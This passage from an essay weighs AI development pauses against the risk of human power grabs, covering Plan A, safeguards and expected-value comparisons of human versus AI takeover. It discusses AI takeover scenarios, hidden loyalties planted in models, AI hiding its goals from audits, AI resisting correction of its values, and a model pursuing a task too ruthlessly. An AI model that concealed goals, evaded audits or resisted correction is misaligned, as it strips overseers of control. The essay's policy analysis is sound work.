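Before the window opens, nobody can use AI to seize power, so a pause at that stage adds no risk of an AI-enabled power grab while it lasts. Legislators could use the time to decide whom military AI should obey before any army has it.

An early pause has other drawbacks. Bostrom warns that people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. Chips would also accumulate during the pause. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo said that companies might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Progress would then be faster than if nobody had paused, which would shorten the window but could give the first project to restart a larger lead.

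Researchers would probably also learn less from an early pause. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have human-level AI they could deploy, because they can test the real system and use it for safety research. He expects fast progress for about another year, moderate progress for several years and very slow progress after that. So the pause that helps alignment most would come when AI is already very capable, and by then the window has probably opened for at least some groups.

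This favours a short pause, because most of the safety gains come at the start, while the danger of a power grab builds up month by month.

A pause can also create a window that would not otherwise exist. In the earlier example of military robots, alignment becomes hard in 2033, two years before the army has enough robots. If AI research stops for five years from 2031 but factories keep making robots, alignment becomes hard in 2038 instead, and the army's commander has a three-year window. To prevent this, governments would have to limit purchases of military robots as well as AI research.

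Much also depends on what a slowdown limits and how strictly. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord considers a ceiling on AI's capabilities, a limit on how much AI can improve each year, and limits on using AI for AI research. A ceiling low enough to rule out power grabs would keep the window from opening, but a slightly higher one would hold it open. A yearly limit would make the window last longer, along with the rest of AI development.

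Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium stays in force until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. Whoever decided when to lift the moratorium would also decide how long the window lasted, and a ruler who already had obedient AI might never want to lift it.

### Who controls AI during a pause

Two pauses of the same length can carry very different risks of a power grab. If one group has exclusive access to the strongest AI and the hazard rate is 5% a year, the risk over a two-year pause is 9.5%. If many companies and countries have equally good AI and the rate is 0.5% a year, the risk is 1%. These rates are invented, but Bostrom's comparison of three kinds of pause gives reasons to expect the real rates to differ.

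In the first kind of pause, the leading developer uses up its lead by stopping to take extra precautions. This needs no new government powers, and it ends when a competitor catches up. The company's leaders would still have the best AI for a while, but their advantage would shrink every month. Bostrom thought any current lead was only a few months, so such a pause would have to be short.

A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom expects it to increase the risk of a coup by people already in office. A national security exemption would be especially dangerous because AI work would move into the armed forces, where outsiders could see less of it, and the officials enforcing the ban on everyone else would control the strongest systems.

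An international ban with effective inspections might avoid such exemptions, but Bostrom worries that it could become permanent, or that its enforcement system could eventually lead to a worldwide totalitarian government. If enforcement were weak, development might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

### What the main proposals would do about concentrated power

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that many people at the company think the safest course is to reach human-level AI soon and then progress slowly. Supporters argue that coordination is easier while there are only a few leading developers, most of them Western, and that a sudden leap is less likely while fewer unused chips have accumulated. Critics reply that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology.

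In this argument, having few developers is an advantage because they could more easily agree to slow down. But having fewer developers also makes it easier for a few people to gain exclusive access, and the argument does not address human power grabs.

Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching human-level AI quickly and then perhaps pausing before full deployment. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who will die of disease or old age if nothing changes. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives them a longer expected life than never launching it when:

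(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. Waiting can still be better than launching immediately, because safety research lowers *x*. In the more detailed models, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years.

Bostrom mentions coups among the ways a pause could backfire, but his calculations don't give them a separate probability. They count the years people live and the quality of those years, so a coup that killed nobody and left daily life much the same would not change the result. Including the danger of a power grab would probably shorten the best pause, as a higher death rate does in his model.

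The most detailed proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

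Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI's capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s with AI around the level of top human experts. This AI would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, with AI from other companies and countries watching it. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

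Forethought's analysis of coups starts at about the same level of AI, so Plan A would keep the window open for years if that AI obeyed its operators. Kokotajlo's team ranks concentrated power second among the five main problems with superintelligence, behind loss of control. The team's main remedies are to let many companies and countries reach the same level and to make developers publish how they train AI. Outsiders could then check whether a company had given its AI a hidden loyalty, or whether a president had secretly ordered that it obey him in a constitutional crisis.

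Rodriguez asked whether these steps would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they wouldn't be enough, though he considered them the most important ones. He also wants citizens to have honest AI advisers, limits on the use of AI for persuasion, and a dividend paid to everyone from AI-driven growth.

The dividend would give people money but not the power to withhold their work, since only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario. The government could also threaten to stop paying it. Some of the new technology, such as reliable lie detectors, could help either voters or rulers. Voters might demand that politicians answer questions under lie detectors, or a ruler might use them to find potential whistleblowers.

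Kokotajlo claims only that power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the alternatives his team considered, not that it would be less concentrated than it is today. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow the plan. His team gives a 5% to 20% chance that anything like Plan A will happen.

Critics doubt that the plan deals with government power. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the American government might simply take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement would ban a training method if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, considered it unsafe. The strongest states would then largely decide what everyone else could do.

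Plan A eventually closes the window by changing whom AI obeys. Around 2040, once people were very confident that AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while human leaders continued to make policy. If a leader then attempted a coup, the AI would refuse to help. But if people had misjudged its alignment, they would have given a hostile AI control of their most dangerous weapons.

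### Which safeguards would hold

Safeguards could make each month of a pause less dangerous. Most of them depend on alignment to some extent, and a determined leader could remove many of them.

| Safeguard | What it needs from AI | Effect on AI takeover risk | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI to refuse illegal seizures of power | Training must reliably shape its behaviour | Lower, if the training works | Anyone who can retrain the AI |
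| Audits for hidden loyalties | It must be unable to fool the tests | Lower | Company leaders, or a government if the law requires the audits |
| Shared access to strong AI | It must give honest help | Could rise or fall | Developers or governments, except where anyone can download the model |
| Divided authority over AI | It must respect the approval rules | Somewhat lower | A leader who controls the others involved |

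Refusal training uses the same methods as obedience training, so it should work for about as long as obedience training does. But companies also make "helpful-only" models, which aren't trained to refuse, and a plotter inside the company could use one. A commenter on Forethought's report asked why companies needed such models at all. Someone replied that companies could make one only when a particular test required it and delete it afterwards.

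Another commenter worried that if developers gave an AI the wrong values and it defended them against change, nobody could correct it. But if developers can still correct the AI, a leader who controls the developers can order them to remove its refusals. Requiring several independent people to approve any retraining would make this harder, as long as strong security kept plotters and outside hackers from secretly altering the model.

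Audits reduce both risks because they can uncover hidden goals, whether a person planted them or they arose by accident. Audits stop working once AI can hide its goals from every available test. Forethought warns that a chief executive could use advanced AI's research and hacking abilities to create secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. Auditors would therefore need AI nearly as good as the company's.

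Publishing all the research would let many more people look for problems. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR employee, says this would make secret loyalties much harder to insert, but predicts that we will have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditing. Kokotajlo would be very happy with several independent auditors who could check a company's answers against the underlying records. The public would have to trust that neither the company nor the government had corrupted the auditors.

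Shared access would help people who want to stop a power grab, but its effect on the risk of AI takeover is less clear. AI systems from several developers could monitor one another, but the chance that at least one developer is careless rises with the number of developers. Plan A would let people everywhere use the models but would not publish the weights, so that users could not remove the models' refusals.

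Dividing authority over AI restrains the people who command it and makes it harder for a misaligned AI to gain power by winning over one ambitious person. But if the AI no longer follows instructions, requiring several people to approve them doesn't help.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks no single person could remove others, such as government oversight of a company and technical limits built into the AI a company supplies. This is more reassuring about company leaders than about a head of state, who may control the overseers. Safeguards should therefore be in place before the window opens, while officials and soldiers can still refuse an order to remove them.

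A leader could even use the fear of a coup to gain power. The same discussion included a warning that politicians might install their own allies to supervise AI companies and call it a precaution.

### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

The acceptable extra risk of a human power grab depends on how bad it would be compared with an AI takeover. Most people who worry about AI takeover think it would be far worse than a human one, but in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse. He compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that does so for itself.

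He first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from bad behaviour when nobody notices it. Developers can watch AI much more closely and reward it for being kind and honest. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

But neither a human usurper nor an AI that seizes power would be typical of its kind. An AI takeover would mean that training had failed in at least one important respect. Davidson argues that the failure might lie mainly in the AI's willingness to accept human control, and that its values might still be fairly good. A person willing to take over the world, however, is more likely than most to be callous, vengeful or sadistic. Davidson also thinks an AI would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though the human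 could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. Future AI's training may consist mostly of tasks that reward productivity, with little that teaches kindness, in which case the AI might waste much of the future on things that people don't value. A secure ruler would also have less reason to mistreat people than one still fighting for power.

Several LessWrong replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* challenged its case for confidence in AI's values. One commenter said that AI systems often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended. A system meant to identify tumours, for instance, might learn to identify rulers in the pictures instead. The commenter added that the goals of a much more capable system might make no sense to people, and that many such goals would lead to human extinction, which almost no competent human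 wants.

Another participant doubted that history shows how an all-powerful human would behave. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, which limited how many they could kill. A dictator like Hitler who could replace everyone with AI might kill more than 95% of humanity. The first critic answered that even this would be very different from extinction, because the survivors might one day build a better world.

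According to a third reply, the answer depends on how hard alignment is. If it's easy, an AI that takes over may still have mostly good values, and Davidson may be right. If it's hard, AI is more likely to take over and more likely to have terrible values if it does. The July incident gives some reason to doubt Davidson's description of AI as humble and kind, which he based on earlier models. But a model's pursuing a task too ruthlessly doesn't show what it would want if it ruled the world.

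### Judging each measure by its effect on both risks

In the discussion of Forethought's report on coups, Davidson argued that preventing human takeover would be valuable even if it were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people were working to prevent it. A commenter objected that if human takeover were that much less bad, preventing it might do harm.

Suppose a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it. If the chance of AI takeover is 30%, the expected loss is 30%. A human who took over first and prevented AI takeover would reduce the loss to 10%. By this reasoning, a human takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

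The calculation leaves out Finnveden's point that successful coups would mostly happen where alignment was going well. If the chance of AI takeover in those cases were only 5%, a human takeover would double the expected loss, from 5% to 10%. But he agreed that anyone who accepts the one-tenth figure has to be careful about how measures against coups affect the chance of AI takeover.

In Forethought's discussion, Davidson answered that people should judge specific measures by their effects on both risks. He expected alignment audits, protection against tampering with models, monitoring of AI and clear rules for its use in governments and armies to reduce both. He was less sure about transparency on AI's capabilities and on how companies use their chips. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that transparency would hinder it, but Davidson didn't think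 any company deserved that much trust.

His clearest example of a conflict was merging AI projects into one, which he guessed would make AI takeover less likely but human takeover more likely. He therefore thought that people worried mainly about human takeover should be wary of opposing a merger, and that people worried mainly about AI takeover should be wary of promoting one.

The same test applies to a pause. If *w* is how bad a human takeover is compared with an AI takeover, the value of a measure is:

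(reduction in AI takeover risk) + *w* × (reduction in human takeover risk)

Suppose that a two-year pause lowers the chance of AI takeover by two percentage points and raises the chance of human takeover by four. The net benefit is then 2 − 4*w* points, where *w* is how bad human takeover is relative to AI takeover, so the pause is worthwhile only if *w* is below 0.5. If the two are equally bad, *w* is 1 and the net benefit is −2 points. If human takeover is a tenth as bad, the net benefit is 1.6 points. If audits and shared access halved the added risk of human takeover to two points, the pause would be worthwhile if human takeover were even slightly less bad than AI takeover.
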